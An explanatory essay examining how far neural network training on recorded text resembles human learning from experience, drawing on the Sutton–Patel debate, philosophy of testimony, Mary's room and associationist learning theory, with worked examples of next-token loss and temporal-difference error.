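# Human learning from experience and neural network training on data: how far the analogy holds

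## What the comparison claims, and how neural networks are trained

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. They run the program on recorded data, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly whenever the output is wrong. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use a kind of network called a language model, which learns mostly by predicting the next piece of text in books, web pages and other writing. People who explain this often compare it to human learning. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes networks as learning from data "just as we learn from experience".

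In a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton objected that language models learn from training data, not from experience. Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a learner acts and receives rewards. For him, experience is what happens in a learner's own life as it does things and sees what follows. Patel asked what Sutton would call school, if not training data. Sutton answered that school comes late, that it is an exception even among humans, and that nobody should base a theory of learning on it.

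The more general criticism is that a network has only read about the world, while people live in it. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, in a book extract in Big Think, adds that people can think with representations they formed by dealing with objects, space or music, whereas a text-only chatbot has only language. Defenders of the comparison reply that most of what anyone knows about Antarctica, atoms or the Roman Empire also came from books, talk and screens, and that the brain does not store it separately from what people learn firsthand. One writer estimates in *Reading Doesn't Fill a Database, It Trains Your Internal LLM* (TidBITS, 2026) that he has read several thousand books, more than a hundred thousand articles and over a million emails, and he thinks they shaped his mind roughly as training shapes a model.

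### The defender's argument

Written out in full, the argument needs more steps than its defenders usually state:

1. People learn about the world partly from first-hand experience and partly from mediated content.
2. Human perception and learning do not keep the two apart.
3. A neural network trained on recorded data learns from mediated content.
4. If a learner does not keep the two apart, mediated content can do for it whatever first-hand experience does.
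5. A network changes in response to its data in much the way that a person changes in response to mediated content.
6. Therefore a neural network trained on recorded data learns much as a person does.

Premise 2, the claim of no separation, gets most of the attention, but the argument depends at least as much on premises 4 and 5, which usually go unstated. Premise 4 looks doubtful even if one accepts premise 2. A diner who cannot taste the salt and the stock separately in a soup has no reason to think that salt water would be as good as the soup. Similarly, a pupil who reads about volcanoes has already felt heat and seen smoke, and may learn from the reading only because of that experience.

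Patel's question about school therefore establishes less than it seems to, but Sutton's answer also has a gap. Sutton set school aside because squirrels manage without it, and he called language a "small veneer" on what people share with other animals. This is a good reason to study squirrels, but a weaker one for ignoring books when the question is how people come to know what they know. Patel gave the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting, which nobody works out alone and each generation has to copy from its elders. Sutton accepted the example but held that such copying is a small thing on top of trial and error. They still disagree about how much each kind of learning contributes and which depends on the other.

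### First-hand experience and mediated content

First-hand experience is what a learner perceives or does itself, in the presence of what it is learning about. Mediated content is what reaches a learner through speech, text, pictures, film or another record made by someone else. Sutton's notion of experience is narrower than first-hand experience as defined here, because it must include action and consequences as well as perception.

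Whether experience is first-hand depends on the thing learned about. Someone at a lecture on volcanoes has first-hand experience of the lecturer and mediated content about volcanoes, at the same moment and from the same sounds. A defender of language models could argue that they have direct contact with text and only second-hand contact with what it describes.

Some cases are hard to classify as first-hand or mediated. Looking in a mirror is first-hand experience, because the light comes from the object at that moment and nobody has recorded anything. A live video call is mediated, because the learner is not in the other person's presence and sees only what a camera sends, but unlike a book, it lets the learner ask a question or wave a hand and see what happens. A photograph of one's own childhood is a record that someone else made, so a woman who learns from it that she wore a red hat at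 the beach has learned this from mediated content, even though she was there. If she later seems to remember the hat, she may have no way of telling whether the memory comes from the day or the picture.

### Three readings of "does not keep them apart"

The claim of no separation can mean several things, and an argument can slide from one to another without anybody noticing.

On the input reading, both kinds of content enter through the same senses: we use the same eyes to read the word "tiger" and to see a tiger. Hardly anyone would deny this, and little follows from it, though it does answer critics who think that lived experience needs its own channel and that networks lack one. It implies almost nothing about a network that takes in only text, which has no channel that carries both kinds of content.

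The learning reading makes a stronger claim, that both kinds of content change the learner in the same way. Whatever happens in a child's brain when she burns a finger also happens, with different content, when her father tells her that stoves burn. If this is right, and a network's training also resembles the rule by which brains learn, then recorded data would not be the wrong sort of thing to learn from. The second condition needs separate evidence. Even if both hold, the learning reading would not show that a network ends up knowing what a person knows, because one rule can produce very different results from different inputs.

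On the record reading, the learner keeps no usable record of which kind of content taught it something. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France but could not say who told them. If all human knowledge were like this, a network that kept no record of its sources would be no worse off than a person in that respect. How well this reading fits people depends on how good they are at source monitoring, the psychologists' term for working out where a memory or belief came from. The reading covers only what remains after learning, not how the learning happened.

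None of these readings entails another. A person can learn two facts by the same process and still remember where each came from, or learn them by different processes and forget both sources. So if an experiment shows people mistaking a film scene for an event in their own lives, it supports the record reading, but the defender still needs other evidence for the learning reading.

### How a language model learns

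A network's adjustable numbers are called parameters (most are also called weights), and large language models have billions of them. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some preceding text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The correct answer is the token that comes next in the training text, so nobody has to label the data. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) call this training self-supervised for that reason.

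A loss function turns the quality of the predictions into a single number. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and parameters $\theta$, the standard loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss is the sum, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and adds a large amount if that probability was close to 0.

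Training then lowers this number by gradient descent. The procedure calculates how much a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Rothschild (2026) compares these small corrections to those in influential accounts of classical conditioning, in which an animal adjusts its expectations in proportion to its error.

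A toy model that chooses among three tokens can illustrate one training step. After "The stove is", the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.5, "cold" 0.3 and "blue" 0.2, and the text continues with "hot". The loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69 (with natural logarithms). The model's only parameters are three scores, one for each token, and it computes the probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum. The slope of the loss is then −0.5 for the score of "hot", 0.3 for "cold" and 0.2 for "blue". A step of size 1 against the slope raises the score of "hot" by 0.5 and lowers the others by 0.3 and 0.2. The probabilities become roughly 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.38. In a real model, the steps are much smaller and the scores depend on parameters that all tokens share, so a correction made on a sentence about stoves also changes the model's predictions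 about ovens.

The formula has no term for where the text came from. Given the same preceding words, "hot" adds the same amount to the loss whether a burned cook wrote the sentence in a diary, a novelist made it up or another program generated it. The source can still affect training in two ways. Developers decide which texts the sum includes, and they may include more from one source than from another. The preceding text may also contain a byline, a date or a phrase such as "my doctor told me", which the model can use like any other words if they help it predict what comes next. A network may therefore learn to track sources because doing so lowers its loss, but the loss has no separate penalty for failing to.

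Premise 2's contrast between first-hand experience and mediated content doesn't apply to a model trained only on text, because everything such a model learns about stoves is mediated. The closest it could come to making that contrast is to distinguish a witness's report from hearsay or fiction.

Pretraining, the first and largest phase, trains the model to predict text from a broad collection. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, often questions paired with good answers, and commonly with the same loss. In reinforcement learning, the correction comes instead from scores on the model's own answers. A person or an automatic check scores each answer, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. This complicates the critic's view, because the model acts and the consequences change its parameters. Patel raised the example of models that had reached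 gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from finding out what the physical world does. That seems right, though he concedes that such a model can have a goal.

Once training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed while the model answers. The context, which is the text the model has before it, changes from one conversation to the next. If the context includes the fact that the stove is off, the model can use that fact at once, but loses it when the text is gone. Sonya Huang, interviewing Sutton for Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, offered this in-context learning as a sign that chatbots do learn in use. Sutton answered that their weights never change. They were using "learning" to mean different processes. Rothschild distinguishes the slow adjustment of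 parameters from the fast work of the finished network, and the defender's argument is about the slow adjustment. People don't have a separate training phase. Someone who hears a remark over breakfast can use it in her next sentence and also remember it for years.

### Hesse's test for analogies

In 1966, the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a way to examine arguments that infer a further similarity from known ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the method as listing features of the familiar case and the less familiar one in two columns, then sorting the rows. Known similarities form the positive analogy, known differences form the negative analogy, and features of the familiar case that may or may not carry over form the neutral analogy (the terms come from John Maynard Keynes). Only testing can establish whether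 a neutral feature carries over.

| | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Known likenesses | Learns a great deal from what others wrote | Learns from what others wrote |
| | Corrects expectations after errors, in at least some kinds of learning | Corrects parameters after errors |
| Known differences | Acts and sees the consequences from birth | In pretraining, only predicts a fixed text |
| | Learns language from comparatively little data | Needs vastly more |
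| | Goes on learning while using what it knows | Normally keeps its parameters fixed in use |
| Neutral | Can sometimes tell where a belief came from | May or may not track sources |
| | Understands "hot" partly through having felt heat | May or may not get an equivalent from text |

The number of similarities between two cases does not settle whether an analogy holds. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might support life because they too orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons, but his list does not explain what moons have to do with life. Hesse therefore required that the similarities be causally linked, in the familiar case, to the feature being inferred. She also required that the similarities be observable, and that no essential feature of the familiar case be known to be missing from the other. The analogy between heat and a flowing fluid failed this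 last requirement once physicists found that heat is not conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nothing is essential in the abstract. Whether a difference matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. Boxes differ from rectangles in many basic ways, but the fact that a square encloses the most area for its perimeter is still a good hint that a cube encloses the most volume for its surface area.

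Defenders of the analogy rely most on error correction. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that at the level where a model predicts the next token, a person predicts the next sensory input. Patel made a similar point to Sutton, who replied that the next token is what the model should output, not how the world responds to that output. This difference is real and weakens the likeness. Both learners still correct themselves against data, but in pretraining the data never depend on what the learner did.

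Other studies compare learning curves directly. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), researchers trained a network with only 32 hidden units on a small task that people had also learned, with stimuli coded as three two-valued features. The network's progress looked much like people's, and both learned the dominant simple pattern before the finer distinctions. Part of this match comes from the set-up, since the researchers selected the network settings that best reproduced average human accuracy. The experiment did not compare first-hand experience with description, so it bears on premise 5 but not on premises 2 and 4.

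Rothschild also lists differences, namely the volume of data, learning algorithms with no known biological counterpart, and errors that people do not make. Andrej Karpathy, in an interview that Willison (2025) quotes, stresses that brains came from evolution while the models came from imitating what people put on the internet, so developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals.

How much each of these points matters depends on what the analogy is used to show, and it can hold for one conclusion and fail for another. If the conclusion is that a learner can pick up true and useful information about things it has never met, the amount of data hardly matters, because a slow learner still learns. The lack of a body matters only if words need grounding (a connection to the things they are about) before they can inform anyone. If the conclusion is that networks and brains learn by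 the same mechanism, the differences in data and algorithm become serious objections. Rothschild claims only that *if* networks prove to be good models of human learning, certain lessons follow. In copyright disputes, the comparison is used as a reason to treat training like reading. If the conclusion is that a network is as well placed as a person to judge how far to trust what it has learned, similar learning curves are irrelevant, and almost the only row that matters is the one about sources.

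## Philosophical arguments on testimony, pictures and experience

Philosophers use "testimony" for whatever one person tells another as true, whether in court, in conversation or in an encyclopaedia. The word covers much of what language models train on, though not fiction. Most of the philosophical debate about testimony concerns justification, meaning what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. The learning reading of the claim of no separation concerns the causal process by which a remark changes the hearer. Premise 4 of the defender's argument, that mediated content can do whatever first-hand experience does, concerns content, meaning what the learner ends up knowing. Several of the best-known arguments in favour of testimony succeed on justification but have no bearing on process or content.

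### Do hearers need evidence that speakers are reliable?

David Hume remarked that no reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from other people's reports, as Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony*. But in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume held that a report is evidence in the way that smoke is evidence of fire, because people have found that the two usually go together. Someone who had found witnesses wrong as often as right would have no reason to believe the next one. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. It is a view about what justifies trust in testimony, but it comes with an account of how that trust grows as people compare reports with facts. A model trained only on text has no access to the facts apart from the text, so it cannot make that comparison.

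Thomas Reid objected in 1764 that if trust came from experience, small children would be suspicious and adults trusting, when the opposite is true. He inferred that people are born disposed to believe what others tell them, which he called a "principle of credulity", and that experience only teaches them the exceptions. This is a claim about what causes trust. It supports a claim about justification only if people may rely on their inborn dispositions until something goes wrong, as they rely on their eyes. Young children are also more selective about whom they trust than Reid supposed. Einav and Robinson reported in 2011 that four-year-olds prefer an informant who gave right answers unaided to one who needed help.

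A language model can look credulous in Reid's sense. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, an essay that uses GPT-3.5-turbo (an early ChatGPT model) for its examples, suggests that a model answering at once usually repeats the answer in Wikipedia and similar sources. On this account, training gave those sources more weight, and the model has not weighed the evidence itself. Answers that follow written-out reasoning may be different, because the reasoning probably affects them. But even answering at once differs from a child's trust, because a model is trained to predict each text as it stands, including texts that contradict one another, and it can predict what a liar will write next without believing him.

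C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony: A Philosophical Study* (1992) contains the best-known reply to Hume. Hume appealed to "our" observation that reports tend to be true. If this means the observations of humanity, each of us knows about them almost entirely through testimony, so the argument is circular. If it means one person's own observations, nobody has made enough of them. Most people who believe that blood circulates have never examined this for themselves, and someone who doubts a history book will usually check it against other books. Coady concluded that testimony is a basic source of justification, like perception.

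Defenders of the comparison can point out that a person and a text-only model are in a similar position on the Roman Empire, because both can only compare texts with other texts. But a person who hears that there is milk in the fridge can open it and check. Such checks cover a tiny share of what anyone believes, yet they teach people how often speakers go wrong and why, and people apply these lessons to history books. Coady's argument shows that personal checks cannot support all of testimony, but they may still help a great deal. Models trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks get some checks of this kind, since code that follows a mistaken manual will fail when it runs.

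Tyler Burge, in "Content Preservation" (1993), defended trust without appealing to children or to track records. On his view, a person is entitled to accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons against it, because intelligible speech normally comes from a rational being and rational beings normally aim at the truth. Hearing the words then plays the role that memory plays in a long proof, keeping the earlier steps available without adding evidence. This argument concerns only justification and does not support the learning reading. It even separates testimony from perception, since seeing rain gives a person evidence of rain, while for Burge hearing someone say that it is raining only passes on the claim. The argument is also hard to apply to pretraining, because the loss does not depend on whether a text presents its contents as true.

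### Lackey's criticisms and the reader's prior beliefs

Jennifer Lackey argues that both camps are partly right. Against Reid and Burge, she imagines that Sam sees an alien drop what seems to be a diary in English about events on its planet. Sam has no reason to distrust the diary, but he also has no idea whether aliens tell the truth, keep diaries as a joke, or use these words as English speakers do. Lackey thinks it would be irrational for him to believe what he reads, so having no reason for doubt is not enough. Against the reductionists, she points out that a hearer can have excellent reasons to trust someone who is in fact unreliable, for instance because a normally dependable friend has vouched for the speaker. Lackey therefore requires both that the speaker's statement be reliable and that the hearer have some positive reason to accept it.

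A text-only model is in some respects like a reader who has millions of diaries from an alien planet and no way to visit it. The diaries can confirm one another, but only if their writers did not copy from one another, so ten thousand web pages that repeat a claim from one press release count as a single source.

Another of Lackey's cases favours the defender. A teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds nevertheless teaches it accurately, and her pupils come to know something she does not believe. What they can learn depends on her statements rather than her state of mind. By the same reasoning, a model could pick up truths from writers who merely copied them correctly. In *Testimonial authority and knowledge transmission* (2025), Jäger and Shackel also argue that a speaker's knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for a hearer to come to know, based on degrees of belief and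 what the hearer thought beforehand.

How far a hearer should believe a report depends partly on how probable the claim seemed beforehand. Suppose a speaker who knows that a bridge has closed tells two people so, and both consider her report nine times as likely if the bridge has closed as if it has not. One of them had put the chance of a closure at 50%, and by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for revising a probability) her confidence rises to 90%. The other had put it at 1%, and his rises to only about 8%. A careful hearer thus treats the improbability of a claim as a reason to doubt it. In the earlier example of the stove, by contrast, the lower the probability the model had given "hot", the harder training would have pushed it towards "hot". That makes sense for a system that has to predict what people write.

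### From justification to learning

Two sources of justified belief can have equal standing and work by different mechanisms. Memory justifies beliefs, and few philosophers think it derives all its authority from perception, but remembering a face is a different process from seeing one. Even if testimony justifies beliefs without deriving its authority from perception, and is therefore on a par with it, it does not follow that people learn from the two in the same way, as an argument for the comparison might claim.

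The historical positions even point the other way. Reid gave testimony a standing of its own and explained it by a special inborn principle. Hume denied it that standing partly because he thought that one general process, the forming of expectations from repeated experience, produced our trust in witnesses and our expectation that fire burns. The learning reading is thus closer to Hume, who thought less of testimony as an independent source. (Associationism, the tradition that developed his account of the process, is a theory of learning that needs evidence of its own.)

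The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* observes that testimony depends on other sources, such as perception and memory, while they do not depend on it. Talk of parity obscures this asymmetry. A hearer has to perceive the words, and someone at the start of the chain normally has to have found out the fact in another way. Other people can meet this second requirement for a network, as when a model gets the boiling point of nitrogen from text because someone once measured it. This supports the modest conclusion that recorded data can carry true information to a learner that has never encountered the thing described. It does not establish premise 4, because it leaves open how much of what the measurer learned at the bench is preserved in the text.

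### Hearing about rain and seeing through photographs

In *Direct Perception Through Language*, a chapter of her 2004 book *Varieties of Meaning*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan makes a claim about the process of learning: "understanding language is simply another form of sensory perception of the world". On her account, rain sounds different on a roof, on snow and when an English speaker says "It's raining!", and all of these sounds are signs of it. A sign of a sign is also a sign of whatever is at the end of the chain. For example, a hum from the kitchen means that the fridge is running and therefore that the power cut is over.

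Millikan's theory of concepts makes the claim less strange. In *The Language – Thought Partnership*, Millikan (2014) argues that having a concept of dogs or sugar involves a practical, fallible ability to recognise when one is getting information about the same thing again. People recognise a dog by its shape, bark or smell, and none of these ways is more basic than the others. The word "dog" gives them another way. Under the right conditions, the sentences people hear vary with the state of the world, as the light reaching their eyes does, though with far more interference. She adds that everyone has some concepts that depend entirely on language, because they have no way of recognising the thing itself. If she is right, the learning reading is close to the truth for people.

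Osorio-Kupferblum, in *Hearing it rain*, objects that this leaves out most of what perception gives. Someone who hears the dog Fido bark can also notice that he is hoarse, agitated and in the kitchen, and the sentence "A dog is barking" conveys none of this. She adds that hearing the bark gives a person new memories of dogs, whereas the sentence only draws on existing ones. She seems right that perception is richer, but her claim about memory is too strong. A hearer can learn something new from "The dog at number twelve bites cyclists", though only by relying on concepts they already have.

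Other critics dispute the mechanism. On a view that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, a hearer understands a remark by working out what the speaker intends, a step that hearing rain does not require. Millikan rejects that account, and *Why Verbal Understanding is Unlikely to be an Extended Form of Perception* criticises her alternative. Gendler (1998), in *Why Language Is Not a "Direct Medium"*, argues that descriptions and perception are more entangled than Millikan's theory of concepts allows. The example of rain cannot settle how hearers process speech, which is a question for psychology.

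It is unclear whether Millikan's view extends to networks. She does not define the meaning of a sentence by anyone's intentions or thoughts. A honeybee's dance represents the position of nectar because bees that follow it arrive at nectar when the dance corresponds to the place, and the dance can be wrong even if bees have no beliefs. A network could in principle respond to sentences as signs of this kind. But in her theory, a device's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why it survived. The settings that survive pretraining do so because they help to predict text, and they track things in the world, such as rain, only as far as that helps. According to Osorio-Kupferblum, children in Millikan's account first follow objects with several senses and then learn to follow them through talk as well, whereas a text-only model would have to begin with talk.

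Kendall Walton made a similar claim about photographs in "Transparent Pictures" (1984). He held that someone who looks at a photograph of a dead grandfather literally sees the grandfather with the help of the camera, as an astronomer sees a moon with the help of a telescope. He argued that a drawing depends on the scene through the beliefs of the person who draws it, while a photograph depends on the scene whatever the photographer believes. If an explorer hallucinates a dinosaur and sketches what he thinks he sees, the sketch will show a dinosaur, but his photograph will show only trees.

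Texts are not transparent in Walton's sense, even if a machine writes them. Walton considered a device that automatically prints a description of whatever is in front of it. The words would depend on the scene without depending on anyone's beliefs, but reading them would not be seeing the scene, because readers make different mistakes from viewers. Someone looking at a house may mistake it for a barn, whereas a reader is more likely to mistake the word "house" for "hearse". A language model's mistakes may be more like a viewer's. It receives "house" and "hearse" as unrelated tokens, and it might well confuse houses with barns, because people write similar things about both. But nearly all the text it learns from depends on a writer's beliefs, so its reading still fails Walton's test for seeing.

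Critics such as Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll object that people who see a thing normally learn where it is in relation to themselves. Someone who sees a bus through a window knows roughly which way to jump, but someone who sees the same bus in a photograph learns nothing about where it is now, or even whether it still exists. Walton answered that a person can see a flower in a confusing arrangement of mirrors without knowing where it is. This may justify his use of the word "see", but he thereby concedes a difference in content that matters to anyone who has to act. In a passage that Osorio-Kupferblum quotes, Millikan likewise grants that "relations to self" drop out when people perceive through words, and she counts this as a loss of content, not of directness.

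Her distinction applies here. The process could be equally direct in all these cases and still give a person less information. A network trained on photographs loses the same information, since the pictures come from cameras it does not carry and places it has never been. Reynolds (2026) argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that a network trained on captioned images inherits only views that people selected and framed, but that an image it receives while in use gives it a new and separate source of information. A robot with a camera could recover much of what the photograph leaves out.

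### Acquaintance and the case of Mary

Other arguments hold that experience gives a person something that no description can. Bertrand Russell distinguished knowledge by acquaintance, which is direct awareness of a thing, from knowledge by description, which is knowing it only as whatever fits certain words. Nobody alive is acquainted with Bismarck, but people can know him as the first chancellor of the German Empire. Russell also held that we can understand a proposition only if we are acquainted with everything it is made of. If he is right, a learner that has only descriptions understands nothing.

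In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell argued that we are acquainted with sense-data, such as a patch of brown, and know even the table in front of us only by description. His distinction is therefore different from the one between first-hand experience and mediated content. A person looking at a table and a person reading about one both rely on description, though they build it from different sense-data. Critics of networks need the weaker idea that a learner must at some point have been directly aware of something. It is difficult to say what this would mean for a network, or why its tokens could not count as objects of such awareness, without first deciding whether networks are aware of anything.

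The most famous case is Frank Jackson's, from 1982. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* recounts, Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned all the physical facts about colour vision from a black-and-white television. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical. He later gave up the argument, but many philosophers who reject his conclusion still think Mary gains some kind of knowledge, and critics of networks need only this weaker claim.

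Jackson asks what will happen when Mary leaves the room "or is given a color television monitor", a detail that people who cite her case against networks often miss. A colour broadcast is mediated content, and Jackson expects it to teach her what she lacks. His argument therefore suggests that descriptions and black-and-white pictures cannot replace seeing colour, whatever its source. It does not show that first-hand experience is irreplaceable, and it counts much more against a learner restricted to text than against recorded data in general.

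Martine Nida-Rümelin's variation on the case, which the encyclopedia also describes, separates two things that Mary learns at once. Marianna leaves a colourless room for one with red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but no view of the sky. She now knows what blue looks like, but not that other people see this colour when they look at the sky. She might even suppose that the sky looks red to them. In the story, she finds out by seeing the sky, but presumably someone could also point at a blue table and tell her "the sky is like that". Marianna could learn from this remark only because she had seen blue, but she could not have learned the sky's colour just from seeing blue indoors. As with the pupil who reads about volcanoes, the two kinds of content complement each other, and neither replaces the other.

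Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. In his version, someone tries to trick her with a blue banana, and she notices at once because her complete knowledge of the physical facts includes how each colour affects her nervous system. It is hard to have firm intuitions about anyone who knows that much. Dennett's reply does little to support the case for language models, because they train on what people happened to write, which is far less than all the physical facts.

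Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that Mary gains abilities, not a new fact. She can now recognise red by looking, imagine it and remember it. Lewis thought that lessons alone could not give her these abilities, though he allowed that brain surgery might. On his view, experience is hard to replace in practice as a cause of these abilities, but it is not necessary in principle. *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument* (Raymont, 1999) defends Jackson against this reply, and *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* also rejects it. In a well-known objection, Earl Conee argued that a woman who cannot imagine colours would still know what red is like while staring at a tomato. If so, the ability to imagine red is not necessary for knowing what it is like.

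Lewis and Nemirow's reply is useful for networks, whether or not it is the whole truth about Mary, because abilities can be tested. A text-only model cannot pick out the red slide from four because it cannot receive the slides. It may be able to work out that a brick is closer in colour to a ripe tomato than to a lime, and people blind from birth can also learn some such relations. An image model can sort the slides, but this does not settle whether anything looks red to it. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) uses Mary to argue that a model's ability to talk about consciousness does not imply that it has experiences. That seems correct, but a network without experience could still acquire information much as people acquire it from books. The paper's conclusion matters to the analogy only if learning "as a person does" includes learning what things are like.

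### Whether a language model can receive testimony

Recent work on testimony and AI tends to treat the model as a speaker. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis at Virginia Tech, notes that philosophers usually define testimony by the speaker's communicative intentions, which present AI systems probably lack. This is not a problem when the model is the recipient, because most of the people who wrote its training data did intend to communicate, though not with a network.

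Reynolds denies that a model is an ordinary hearer. In his view, it inherits the products of testimony but takes no part in the exchange, because it does not trust a speaker under shared norms. But a person who reads a stranger's old letters takes no part in the exchange either, and she can still learn from them that the stranger's sister died in 1911. So a model is not disqualified from learning from testimony just because nobody addressed it.

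A better reason for doubt is that pretraining has no separate step for accepting a claim. A person can understand a sentence without believing it, and testimony teaches her something about the world when she goes on to accept it. One could reply that acceptance shows up in how a model later uses a claim. If a model gives Canberra as the capital of Australia and then relies on this to plan a journey, it treats the claim much as a believer would. On this view, a model can acquire something like belief from testimony, though it is hard to identify when acceptance occurs.

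Reynolds thinks the more important question is what can correct the learner. He calls an output answerable to its subject if a mismatch between the two can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. For example, if a calibrated instrument reports "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", a different amount of lead would have produced a different number. A text-only system might print the same sentence because such numbers are common in such reports. The sentence would mean the same thing and might even be true, but it would not depend on how much lead the sample contains.

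Training can pass on earlier corrections. If chemists fixed their mistakes before they published, a model trained on their papers benefits, and Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. The benefit depends on why the writers made their corrections, since a large body of propaganda may also have been constantly revised, but to persuade. Inherited corrections also don't reflect anything that has changed since training ended. Search tools, sensors or a user who checks the answer can supply that information, though a correction made in a chat normally lasts only as long as the chat.

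The comparison with people is closer than critics suggest in that a person who left school in 1990 also carries facts that were right at the time. It is weaker in that she can discover what has changed by reading a timetable or missing a train. Reynolds considers Izzy, an imaginary character whom Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) place in a sensory-deprivation chamber from birth, with a text screen as his only contact with the world. They argue that Izzy's words can still refer to things outside, a question that belongs to the debate on grounding. Reynolds grants this but replies that Izzy can find out he is wrong only if someone types it. Since Izzy is human, this limitation comes from the text-only channel and not from the lack of a brain.

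Lackey's case of the "almost liar" shows that true testimony can fail to give the listener knowledge. As rodney retells it on the personal blog *sotto voce*, Jill tells Phil she saw an orca, and she did. But she is starting a whale-watching business and would have said so even if she hadn't, so Phil does not gain knowledge from her. On the blog, rodney suggests that the outputs of AI systems may be like Jill's report. The case also applies to their training data, which include a great deal of text by people with something to sell. Phil might learn about the business and change his mind, but a model can do so only if Jill's text, or other text about her, reveals her motive.

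Models can evaluate informants in their context more thoroughly than pretraining evaluates its sources. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model reads a twenty-week log of when two informants, Oren and Teo, were right and wrong. The model has to count how often each was right and choose which one to ask. Hume required this kind of comparison between reports and outcomes, although here the model only reads about the outcomes. Another version uses religious claims, such as that God answers prayer, for which such a log would be hard to compile. Choosing the better informant would show that a model can weigh testimony in its context, but not that the testimony in its training data was weighed as carefully when its parameters were set.

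### What argument alone cannot settle

Philosophical argument can show that testimony and experience could have equal standing as sources of knowledge without working by the same mechanism, but it cannot show whether their mechanisms are in fact alike. Millikan and her critics agree that people can learn about rain from a sentence, but they would have to study people to find out whether hearing the sentence leaves the same kind of trace as hearing the rain, and whether people later confuse the two. Reid and Hume disagree about how children come to trust testimony, so studies of four-year-olds can count against either view.

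Nobody can deduce from Mary's story how much of the structure of colour survives in ordinary English, or how far a learner could get with that alone. Reynolds predicts that text-trained models will keep the general patterns of what people report better than exact quotations, authors and sources. If he is right, such models resemble people who know that Paris is the capital of France but have forgotten who told them. The prediction could be false, or it may hold for only some kinds of text.

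## Theories of learning that treat all input alike

Associationism, the tradition that developed Hume's account of learning, holds that people and animals learn by gradually strengthening and weakening associations in response to experience. Many associationists add that one or two learning rules govern this process for everything from food to language. Such a learner would have no special procedure for learning from books. The theory is therefore an obvious place to look for support for the learning reading, on which first-hand experience and mediated content change the learner in the same way.

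Critics often objected that such rules are too weak. The philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" why networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Rothschild argues that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has made this objection untenable, because a gradual error-correcting procedure now produces systems that write poetry and beat people at chess. His argument does not address whether people learn this way.

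### One procedure for text, images and games

Rothschild's central concept is supervised learning. In the textbook case, the training data pair each input with a correct output, such as a photograph with the label "cat" or "not cat", and training brings the system's guesses closer to the labels. Rothschild points out that supervised learning does not require a person to write the labels. The data only need to supply a target precise enough to correct each guess, as the next word does in language modelling.

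Developers train an image generator by adding a known amount of random noise to a picture and having a network predict that noise from the noisy picture. They know the right answer because they added the noise themselves. The trained network can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

Chess looks harder still, because the players learn only at the end of a long game who has won, and the result does not show which moves were good. Temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton helped to invent, gets round this by training the system to predict how promising each position is. Its error after each move is

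$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the system's predicted value for the old position, $V(s')$ is its prediction for the new one, $r$ is any reward received on the way, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose the system rated a position at 0.5 and rates the next one at 0.7, with no reward yet and no discount. The error is 0.2, so training raises the earlier prediction. The later prediction serves as the label for the earlier one until the game ends and there is a real result to use.

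Rothschild admits that one can attach a score to almost any problem, so it would mean little that these problems can take this form. He finds it surprising that networks can solve them once they do. Networks can't solve everything, though. He notes, for example, that networks trained on observations of moving bodies still fail to recover Newton's laws.

He also limits his conclusion. The procedure works only inside structures that engineers designed, such as networks that process every small patch of an image in the same way, and the older associationists had nothing comparable. A shared procedure also does not rule out inborn expectations about number, space or other agents, for which developmental psychologists have evidence. A child and a network with the same learning rule could therefore learn different things from the same story if the child already expects characters to have goals.

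Rothschild's conclusion also falls short of the learning reading because his evidence, that similar training works for language, pictures and games, concerns uniformity across subjects. The learning reading requires uniformity across sources, so that a person learns in the same way from being burned and from being warned about burns. It would be odd for a general rule to cover chess and grammar but not warnings, but the success of chess programs does not test whether it covers warnings.

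### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

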